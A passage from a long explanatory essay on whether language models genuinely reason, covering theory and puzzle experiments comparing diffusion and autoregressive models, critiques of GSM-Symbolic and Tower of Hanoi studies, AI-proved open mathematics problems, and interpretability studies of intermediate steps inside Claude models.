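- Some problems don't seem to allow a large saving from parallel work at all. One example is linear programming, which means maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. Svete and Sabharwal expect autoregressive models to be more efficient on these, since they can reuse stored activations.

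The proofs describe an idealised model. A planner chooses which positions to fill and a predictor fills them, although Svete and Sabharwal also show that a single network can do both by using its confidence. The planner may reopen positions that are already filled, which LLaDA's sampler never does. A model without this ability can imitate one that has it, but needs more space. The numbers inside the network have fixed precision, and its vectors get longer as the input grows. The network also receives information about each position that it couldn't compute itself, including the results of divisions.

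The model needs the planner to benefit from extra steps. Suppose a model fills positions in random order and still predicts every token correctly from the tokens already filled in. Sometimes it has to fill in the answer first, while everything else is blank, so it must be able to solve the whole problem in one pass. Svete and Sabharwal prove that such a model gains nothing from its extra steps.

But a free choice of order doesn't add power by itself. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares any-order and left-to-right generation with the same kind of network, an equally long canvas up to a constant factor, and one token per step. The left-to-right model can reproduce the other model's work by writing each token together with its position. Diffusion's theoretical advantage therefore comes from filling several positions at once. *Diffusion Language Models are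 Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2025) describes the same advantage in terms of circuits. A diffusion model needs as many steps as the circuit has layers, whereas an autoregressive model needs about as many as the circuit has gates.

### New York or Los Angeles

Merging shuffles in parallel is safe because each merged shuffle has only one correct value. When there is a real choice to make, filling several positions at once can go wrong. Suppose two blank positions must read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", and each is right half the time. In one denoising step, the model computes

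p(first, second | canvas) = p(first | canvas) × p(second | canvas)

For the first position, it correctly gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 50% each, and for the second it correctly gives "York" and "Angeles" 50% each. If the sampler draws both tokens in the same step, it gets a mismatched pair half the time:

| Pair | Correct probability | Probability when drawn independently |
|---|---|---|
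| New York | 50% | 25% |
| Los Angeles | 50% | 25% |
| New Angeles | 0% | 25% |
| Los York | 0% | 25% |

The network's predictions are perfect in this example, so more training wouldn't help, but a second denoising step would. Once the first step fills in "New", the probability of "York" rises to 100%.

Taking the most probable token at each position isn't a reliable solution either. If the correct probabilities are 40% for Los Angeles, 30% for New York and 30% for New Orleans, the most probable token is "New" (60%) in the first position and "Angeles" (40%) in the second, so the sampler would print "New Angeles" every time.

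The error from filling in several tokens at once depends on how much the tokens reveal about one another. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) proves an upper limit on the sampling error that grows with this shared information and, for a suitable schedule, shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T steps. If the prompt asks where the Empire State Building is, both words of "New York" are already nearly certain, so the model can fill them in together with little error.

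Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* that the number of steps needed for long texts depends on how one measures errors. They first used perplexity, which reflects how plausible the tokens are on average. For simple artificial languages in which each token depends only on the few before it, they proved that the number of steps needed for a good perplexity doesn't have to grow with the length of the text. But one wrong token can make a whole calculation wrong, so they also measured the share of sequences that contain any error. They constructed an artificial language in which more than half of the sequences will be wrong unless the number of steps grows at least in proportion to the length. As an example of how errors accumulate, ten independent city names, each filled in a single step as in the table, would all be right only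 once in 1,024 attempts on average.

Experiments by Feng and colleagues followed the same pattern. On artificial languages with sequences of up to 512 tokens, diffusion models needed about 64 steps to match the perplexity of autoregressive models of the same size. Even with 2,048 steps, the diffusion models produced some faulty sequences, while the autoregressive models produced none. The researchers also tested a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Its accuracy fell sharply when it used fewer steps than tokens.

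Feng and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Svete and Sabharwal, who need only about log N steps for regular languages, because the tasks differ. Feng and colleagues require a model to generate varied sequences with the right probabilities, and their diffusion models choose positions at random. Svete and Sabharwal study problems with one correct answer and let the model choose which positions to fill. Written reasoning is somewhere in between. The product of 3 and 4 is fixed, but there are many ways to phrase the sentence around it, and a harder problem may have several valid solutions that a model must not mix.

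Being able to change tokens after writing them can also reduce the number of steps a model needs. Suppose a model must generate random strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. It could first fill the canvas with random digits, then replace each digit with 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and with 0 if it doesn't, treating the string as a circle. The number of changes around a circle is always even, so two steps are enough for any length. Jiang and colleagues prove that a diffusion model that can neither revise nor remask tokens can't generate these strings in a fixed number of steps. The proof doesn't cover a model with spare room on the canvas, which could write the random digits there first.

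### Countdown

The theorems establish what some set of weights could do. To see what training produces, researchers have used number puzzles, where they can control the training data and check every answer. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. With 97, 38, 3 and 17 and a target of 14, one solution is 97 − 38 = 59, 59 − 17 = 42, 42 / 3 = 14. The arithmetic is easy, but a correctly calculated first step can leave numbers that cannot reach the target.

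Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, generated 500,000 Countdown problems, kept a tenth of the target numbers out of the training data for testing, and trained both kinds of model to print solutions. Their own diffusion model gives extra weight in training to tokens that are hard to predict. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Parameters | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
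|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, trained from scratch | 85 million | 95.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 |
| LLaMA, autoregressive, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 96.5 | 51.1 | 7.4 |
| D3PM, an earlier diffusion method | 85 million | 99.4 | 83.1 | 27.6 |
| Ye and colleagues' diffusion model | 85 million | 99.5 | 91.5 | 46.6 |

The autoregressive model seems to have failed because this format made it commit to its first equation immediately, with no room to try alternatives. On problems with four numbers, its arithmetic was wrong in 0.2% of first equations, 7.2% of second equations and 48.9% of third equations. Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and a target of 87, it wrote 51 − 40 = 11, 16 × 4 = 64, and then 11 + 64 = 87. The real sum is 75. After the first two equations, no correct third equation could reach 87, so the model wrote a false one.

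Autoregressive models do much better with that room. On the related Game of 24, GPT-4 solved 7.3% of problems when it answered directly, 4.0% with an ordinary chain of thought, and 74.0% when a separate program made it propose partial solutions, evaluate them and go back. Ye and colleagues' small diffusion model, trained on such puzzles, solved 76.0% without a search program. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these scores don't show how well current models would do.

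In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, the diffusion model still solved 75% of the four-number problems with a single denoising step, which makes it harder to credit its success to repeated refinement. All its tokens then came from one forward pass over a blank canvas, so no token could depend on which others were chosen. If the network had split its probability between several solutions, the output would often have mixed them, like "New Angeles". The network must therefore usually have given most of the probability to one solution within that single pass. Extra steps mattered more with five numbers, where one step solved only 12.7% of the problems.

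The large advantage may not carry over to general-purpose models. *LaDiR* (2025) presents a system that reasons by diffusion over vectors and compares it with fine-tuned versions of LLaMA 8B and LLaDA 8B on four-number Countdown. The system beat LLaMA by more than 25% and LLaDA by more than 20%, so LLaDA's lead over LLaMA seems to have been small.

### Sudoku and the order of the cells

Ye and colleagues also trained their models on 100,000 Sudoku puzzles. A diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved all of the test puzzles, whereas the autoregressive model trained from scratch solved 20.7% and a fine-tuned LLaMA with 13 billion parameters solved 32.9%. The autoregressive models had to output the 81 digits in reading order, even when the first blank was one of the hardest cells to fill.

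In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) removed this constraint while keeping the model autoregressive. Their model writes each cell as three tokens, for its row, column and value, so it can fill the grid in any order while still generating text from left to right. Yang and colleagues later used essentially the same method in their proof. Shah and colleagues trained a model with 42 million parameters on 1.8 million puzzles, all of which a conventional solver could complete with seven standard strategies and no guessing. The model solved 7.2% of new puzzles when the training solutions listed the cells in reading order, and 87.2% when they followed the order in which the solver had filled the cells. A search that kept the five most probable partial solutions raised the latter figure to 94.2%.

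The training data listed cells and values in a helpful order, without explaining the strategies. To find the remaining weakness, Shah and colleagues had the solver choose each next cell, so that the model predicted only the value. The share of correct cells rose from 94.2% to 99.0%, so the model's main difficulty was finding an easy cell.

Shah and colleagues also looked for an intermediate result that Sudoku players often use, a list of the digits still possible in each empty cell. For every empty cell, they compared the solver's list with the same number of the model's most probable digits. The lists overlapped by 93% on average with 35 cells filled and by 99% with 75 filled, even though the model had never seen such lists in training. This suggests that the network computes something like a list of candidates. But the comparison covered only puzzles that the model solved, and they didn't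 test whether altering the candidates for one cell changed the model's choice in another. This evidence therefore supports the first condition for inference better than the second, which requires the intermediate results to cause the answer.

A diffusion model doesn't need a solver to choose the order in which it fills cells. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, point out that a masked diffusion model trains on every possible pattern of blanks, including many that are extremely hard to fill. At generation time, the sampler can avoid the hard ones by choosing positions where the network is more certain. They tried one rule that picks the cell whose leading digit has the highest probability, as LLaDA's sampler does, and another that picks the cell with the largest margin between its two leading digits. If one cell has 5 at 48% and 7 at 47%, and another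 has 3 at 45% and nothing else above 10%, the first rule picks the first cell, despite the near tie, and the second rule picks the second cell.

On Shah and colleagues' puzzles, the choice of rule made an enormous difference:

| Model | Order of cells | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 42 million parameters | Reading order | 7.2% |
| Autoregressive, 42 million | Learned from the solver | 87.2% |
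| Diffusion, 6 million | Random | 6.9% |
| Diffusion, 6 million | Highest probability | 18.5% |
| Diffusion, 6 million | Largest margin | 89.5% |

The last three rows use the same trained network, so a diffusion model's score always reflects both the network and its sampler. The 18.5% also casts doubt on Ye and colleagues' perfect result, which came from the highest-probability rule and a model of the same size. Kim and colleagues conclude that the puzzles Ye and colleagues used must have been much easier.

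On harder puzzles, which required guessing or strategies missing from the training data, the diffusion model with the margin rule solved 49.9% and the solver-trained autoregressive model solved 32.6%. This is some evidence of a procedure that works beyond familiar cases, though both models were much less accurate than on easier puzzles. Whether one rule is better may also depend on the task. On Zebra puzzles, where the player works out from clues who lives in which house, the two rules did about equally well, at 98.5% and 98.3%. Hong, Lee and Ye (2026), in *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond*, instead train a diffusion model to learn its generation order along with its predictions.

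Neither model in the table can erase a wrong digit. Yang and colleagues trained a diffusion model that can erase a filled cell and try another value. After training on only 100 puzzles, the 1.2-million-parameter model solved 99.3% of Sudoku puzzles. They also proved that a model that never erases has to keep every intermediate result on the canvas, so problems that require long searches can need impractically large canvases.

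### What a proof of capacity leaves open

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Ye and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a small route-finding task that requires looking a few nodes ahead to choose the right branch. They gave autoregressive and diffusion models the same three-layer architecture and 50,000 training examples. The diffusion model solved every case, while the autoregressive one did little better than guessing whenever it had to look more than one node ahead. An autoregressive model with 1.5 billion parameters still failed, but a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B succeeded. A lack of layers can't explain the original failure, since three were enough for the diffusion model. Svete and Sabharwal leave open whether a real model could learn the planner in their proof, but they suspect it would be difficult because the planner relies on division and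 remainders.

Proofs of what a model can't do are more useful for interpreting a trained model than proofs of what it can do. If a model reliably solves cup problems that are too long for any single pass of its network, the tokens it writes must carry part of the computation. A standard Sudoku has 81 cells, so the theorems don't rule out solving it in one pass. A correct solution therefore doesn't show whether the model needed its intermediate steps. Even where the tokens must carry the computation, they don't have to be a readable argument. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer writes the moves of a Turing machine, and it would work just as well if each symbol were replaced with its own arbitrary word.

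## Does performance hold when problems are altered, harder or new?

A model that has memorised the answer to a problem should fail when someone changes the numbers. If it has memorised a type of solution, it should fail when the problem gets much longer or needs a combination it never saw in training. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Apple and Arizona State University tested models in these ways and concluded that their reasoning was mostly pattern matching. People still quote these results, but follow-up studies have traced a good part of them to flaws in the tests. Since then, models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

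### The same sum with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems, into templates with variables for the names and numbers. Each template produced 50 new versions that need the same steps as the original. The team tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt. They also wrote harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with one added clause that has no bearing on the answer. The table shows percentage scores for five of the models:

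| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct (Meta) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models replicate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They also suspected that some GSM8K questions had leaked into that data. A leak would explain the drop, but not why Gemma2 still solved 79.1% of the new versions, whose answers it can't have memorised.

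For most models, the drop may be due to chance. A score on 100 questions is imprecise, since a model that solves 82% of such questions on average can easily get 78 or 86 right on one test. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original questions as exact in their significance test. They grant that their results are no longer statistically significant under the assumptions in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), which sets out this criticism.

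*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-ran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a method that gives each template its own baseline difficulty, so that fifty versions of one hard question don't count as fifty independent failures. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. In five of the eight, the effect also disappeared under all four alternative prompts tested, two of which had the model write a short program and leave the arithmetic to a computer. For those five models, the original result was a poor guide to whether they could work out which steps a problem needs.

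The inconsistency that Mirzadeh and colleagues found is harder to dismiss. They arranged the new questions into 50 sets, each with one version of every template, and Gemma2's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. If the model had always solved the same 79 templates and failed the other 21, it would have scored 79 on every set. It always chose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the difference. The model must have solved some versions of a question and failed others that need the same steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they wouldn't expect this from a pupil who understands the mathematics. Many teachers would expect it even from such a pupil, but a reliable algorithm shouldn't solve only some versions of a question.

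The models' scores differed more clearly on the harder versions. One original question is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The hardest version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. Gemma2 scored about half as high on such questions as on the ordinary versions. o1-preview's score didn't fall at all, which counts against a general conclusion about what language models can't do.

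### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops in accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Several models did no better when the eight worked examples in the prompt were versions of the same question without the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them.

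But math problems don't usually include irrelevant details, so a solver might reasonably assume that the five small kiwis matter. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a forum post, tested this explanation in 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't published its irrelevant-clause questions, so Claude Opus wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Scores fell about as far as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were irrelevant and kept only 117. It rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", for example, which leaves some doubt about which price applies, but kept a clause offering a bulk discount for a larger order than the one in the question. On the 117 problems, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

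GPT-4o is the most informative of the three because the test used the same version as in 2024, so its recovery must be due to the choice of questions, not to two years of progress. But the audit may have removed hard questions along with unfair ones, because a clause that one language model confidently labels irrelevant is probably easy for other language models to ignore. Claude Opus, as a second auditor, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the loss was still insignificant.

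Ambiguity also doesn't explain every mistake in the original study. One question gave the current prices of some school supplies, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and asked how much the customer should pay now. The o1-preview model took 10% off the current prices. The irrelevant-clause test shows that models from 2024 could misread a question, but it is only weak evidence that they couldn't carry out the steps once they had read it correctly.

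### Towers and boats

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) made problems longer without changing their rules. Their best-known test is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, had to print every move, and a program checked each one.

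Claude solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time. The models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks and was close to zero beyond a certain size. Three other puzzles followed the same pattern. Long written reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on the easiest ones, versions of the same models without it did as well or better. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, even though most had plenty of room left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. This last result is the most damaging, since a system that can follow a procedure should benefit from having it written out.

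Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only about 12 disks, and models sometimes stopped early after writing that the full list would be too long. This is a fair objection to the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those with more than 12 disks. But the token limit doesn't explain the failures with 8 disks, where a full solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. The first illegal move there typically came around move 40, and stopping early to save space wouldn't cause an illegal move.

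Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked. The trial was small, and it is weak evidence of inference because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models could have recalled the program.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the space explanation. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and began each request from the current position of the disks. The model still had trouble at around 8 disks. Two copies of it working in dialogue began to have trouble at 4 disks, often moving back and forth without end.

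A small, constant error rate could produce much of this sudden drop. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake would finish 73% of 5-disk puzzles, 28% of 7-disk puzzles, 8% of 8-disk puzzles and 0.6% of 9-disk puzzles. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the score collapses even though the model's procedure hasn't changed. Splitting the task into shorter requests wouldn't help, because the model would still have to get just as many moves right. However, random sampling can't be the main source of the errors, since R1 also collapsed when it always took the most probable token.

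On this account, a model can have a procedure for solving the puzzle and still be unable to carry it out for hundreds of moves. That would be unreliable inference rather than the lack of a procedure, though the unreliability would matter a great deal in practice.

The results on River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, don't fit a constant error rate. In this puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude got through more than 100 moves of a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi, but usually broke the rules of River Crossing by about the fifth move.

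In this part of the study, Shojaee and colleagues mistakenly counted the models' answers to puzzles with six or more pairs as failures, although these puzzles have no solution when the boat has three seats. They now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and point out that most of their models already failed on the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. Their results show that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs in a two-seat boat. With four seats, it reliably got 100 pairs across in almost 200 crossings. That solution is long but simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, where very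 few sequences of crossings work.

Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models were trained on fewer examples of them than of the Tower of Hanoi. If so, familiarity explains the difference in performance between the two puzzles better than the number of steps does. Testing this properly requires control over the training data, which outside researchers don't have for commercial models.

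### Models with a known education

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues got this control by training small models from scratch on an artificial task. The models learned two operations on short strings of letters. Rotation replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. A shift moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

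On combinations from the training data, the models got everything right. The table shows the percentage of correct intermediate steps and answers on combinations that were missing from it:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Written step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift, shift | Shift, shift | 100 | 0.01 |
| All except rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
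| Rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0 | 100 |
| Shift, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0 | 100 |

Rotating ABCD twice gives NOPQ and then ABCD again. A model that had never seen a double rotation would write NOPQ correctly and then shift it to OPQN, because a shift followed the rotation in the most similar training examples. In the last two rows, the order of the two operations makes no difference to the final string, so a model trained on "rotate, shift" could repeat that routine when asked for "shift, rotate". It would write NOPQ instead of BCDA after the first step but still reach the correct answer, OPQN.

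These models learned whole routines rather than two operations they could recombine, so they fail the requirement that the same procedure work on new cases. The experiment also shows that correct written steps and correct answers can occur without each other, which is relevant to whether written reasoning produces the answer.

It is less clear how far this applies to large language models. Two operations give only four combinations, so a model that has seen three of them has little reason to learn the operations separately. A general-purpose model trains on a vast number of combinations and can't store a separate routine for each. Zhao and colleagues report that larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also got worse as the test moved away from the training data. But they also found that adding a tiny share of the missing combination, about 0.015%, to the training data was enough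 for a model to learn it quickly.

They support their argument with a theorem. In simplified form, it states that

error on new problems ≤ error on training problems + 2B × distance + a term that shrinks with more data

where B is the largest possible error on one problem and the distance measures how much the new problems differ from the training problems. This is an upper limit. A larger distance allows more errors but doesn't force the model to make them, so the theorem is compatible with a model that generalises perfectly.

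### Theorems that nobody had proved

Soon after the Apple study, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine describes "intellectual whiplash" at how quickly the scientific picture changed. Olympiad problems are new each year, but they resemble earlier ones, and the people who set them know the solutions. Open problems are a stricter test because no solution exists for a model to memorise.

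On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% there is a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One result is a method for computing Fourier transforms, a basic tool of signal processing, that is in theory very slightly faster than the standard method.

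In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AIs, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

A correct proof of an open problem rules out the possibility that the model memorized the answer, provided the problem was actually unsolved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some had been solved years earlier without the site recording it. A model could have found such a solution in its training data. An overlooked solution is much less plausible for the Riemann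 hypothesis, which mathematicians had watched closely for more than a century.

A new proof can be built from familiar parts. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems and called both solutions "deeply creative". The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Human mathematicians also usually work by combining known techniques in ways that nobody had tried, and this counts as inference on the standard used here. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) and expects that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas in the 372 papers once they understood them.

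Blind trial and error isn't a realistic explanation either. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, but a single line of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. Something in the model must have directed it towards promising steps. A model might find counterexamples by trying many cases, but most of the results are general proofs. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results.

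A checked proof doesn't show how the model found it. Lean confirms that the theorem follows from the lemmas, the smaller results that a proof builds on. This would be true even if the model had thought of the main idea first and filled in the lemmas afterwards. Showing that a lemma influenced the model's later steps would require examining the model's activations, or at least its working notes.

OpenAI has released very little of this material. Only ten of the papers come with the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts, and Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". The papers may be even further from the original reasoning. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts for ten earlier results in August with the model's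 help, after it had found the arguments.

A proof also doesn't show that a model is reliable. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes such results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematical research. One success is enough for that, however many other attempts fail, and OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to obtain the 372 results. GSM-Symbolic measures how often a model fails on problems that it can usually solve. The same model could prove a new theorem and miscount kiwis in a word problem, and neither result would invalidate the other.

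### Running the same tests on diffusion models

The experiments with altered questions, puzzles and letter strings all used autoregressive models, so their results may not apply to diffusion models. The closest comparison so far is the Sudoku experiment by Kim and colleagues, where a small diffusion model did better than a larger autoregressive one on puzzles harder than its training data. The diffusion model still solved only about half of them.

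A fair test of a diffusion model on altered questions would have to keep the sampler's settings fixed, because changing those settings shifted LLaDA's GSM8K score far more than new names and numbers shifted the scores of most models in GSM-Symbolic. Researchers would also have to check whether longer or unfamiliar questions need more denoising steps, since using too few steps could also lower accuracy.

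The Tower of Hanoi might not separate diffusion models from autoregressive models well, because DiffusionGemma could choose the order in which it generates the moves only within a 256-token canvas. At ten tokens per move, a canvas would hold about 25 moves, and an 8-disk solution would fill about ten canvases.

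## Do autoregressive models work out intermediate steps internally?

Tests with altered questions, puzzles and open problems measure only what a model writes, so they don't show whether it can compute several steps in a single forward pass, without writing any of them down. In the apple problem, the model would have to compute the 12 before writing its first word. Researchers look for such hidden steps by making a model answer immediately, then reading or altering its activations.

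### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might get there as a person would, by going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Or its training data might have contained so many similar sentences that "Dallas" and "capital" lead straight to "Austin".

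Single neurons in these networks often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The team therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a little text and often matches a recognisable concept. For the Dallas prompt, they graphed which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital, and the two paths met at "Austin".

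The substitute only approximates Claude, so the graph is a hypothesis about the real network. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the California features. When they turned the Texas features down and the California features up on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

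This is causal evidence for an intermediate step, but the California features might have carried a trace of "Sacramento", since that is also the answer to the Oakland prompt. Copying the 27 in the apple example would similarly copy over a finished answer.

The graph also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses two-step reasoning alongside this shortcut. The swap doesn't show how much each contributes in an ordinary run, because suppression pushes features to negative values they wouldn't normally reach.

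The team reports that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the network does. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a position drew on one word and ignored another. The Dallas experiment shows that a commercial model can take an intermediate step without writing it out, but it provides little evidence of how often models do so.

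### Swapping a spider for an ant

A newer method allows the same kind of swap on many more prompts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into words. For each layer ℓ it uses a matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

which describes how a small change to the activation h at that layer changes the last layer's activations, at the same position and at later ones. The average covers a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that the model itself uses to score tokens, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text.

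*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in a survey of the field that older lenses mostly estimate the next token and give researchers little to intervene with. The Jacobian lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. To swap two concepts, researchers measure how far the activation extends along each concept's direction, swap the two values, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

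One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step prompts, with a randomly chosen replacement from the same category, the swap made the answer matching the replacement the top one in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Merely disturbing the network wouldn't regularly have produced the answer that fits the replacement.

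Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the representation of the intermediate concept already contains the answer. If the "spider" direction contained a trace of "8", swapping it should work at the same depth as swapping the answers directly, but the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network. In another experiment, the same swap of France for China changed the answer to China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question, which a trace of "Beijing" alone can't explain.

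That experiment was less successful overall. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps made the correct new answer rank first, and 101 did when the swap was applied at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other part of its activations, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

Longer sums worked better. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49 immediately. The lens showed 21 reaching the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 a little later, and 49 only near the end. Activation patching confirmed that the calculation depends on the activations at those depths. This problem is almost the same as the apple problem, and its steps appear in the right order within one forward pass.

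In the same study, Gurnee and colleagues found that a concept can be legible in the activations without affecting the output, so reading activations without changing them doesn't show whether the model is using the concept. They gave the model Spanish passages with different tasks, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of the tasks. When the task was to name a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the activations changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The same swap had no effect when the task was to continue the passage, which the model did in fluent Spanish.

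The lens can also miss information the model uses. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at roughly the right column, so it must have had some measure of line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. The lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings in the first third of the network are mostly noise.

Probes have a related weakness because much of what they pick up can have little effect on the answer. For 90 two-step prompts, the team built an ordinary probe direction for the missing concept and split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the team stopped the change from spreading back into the lens directions.

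### Choosing the rhyme before the line

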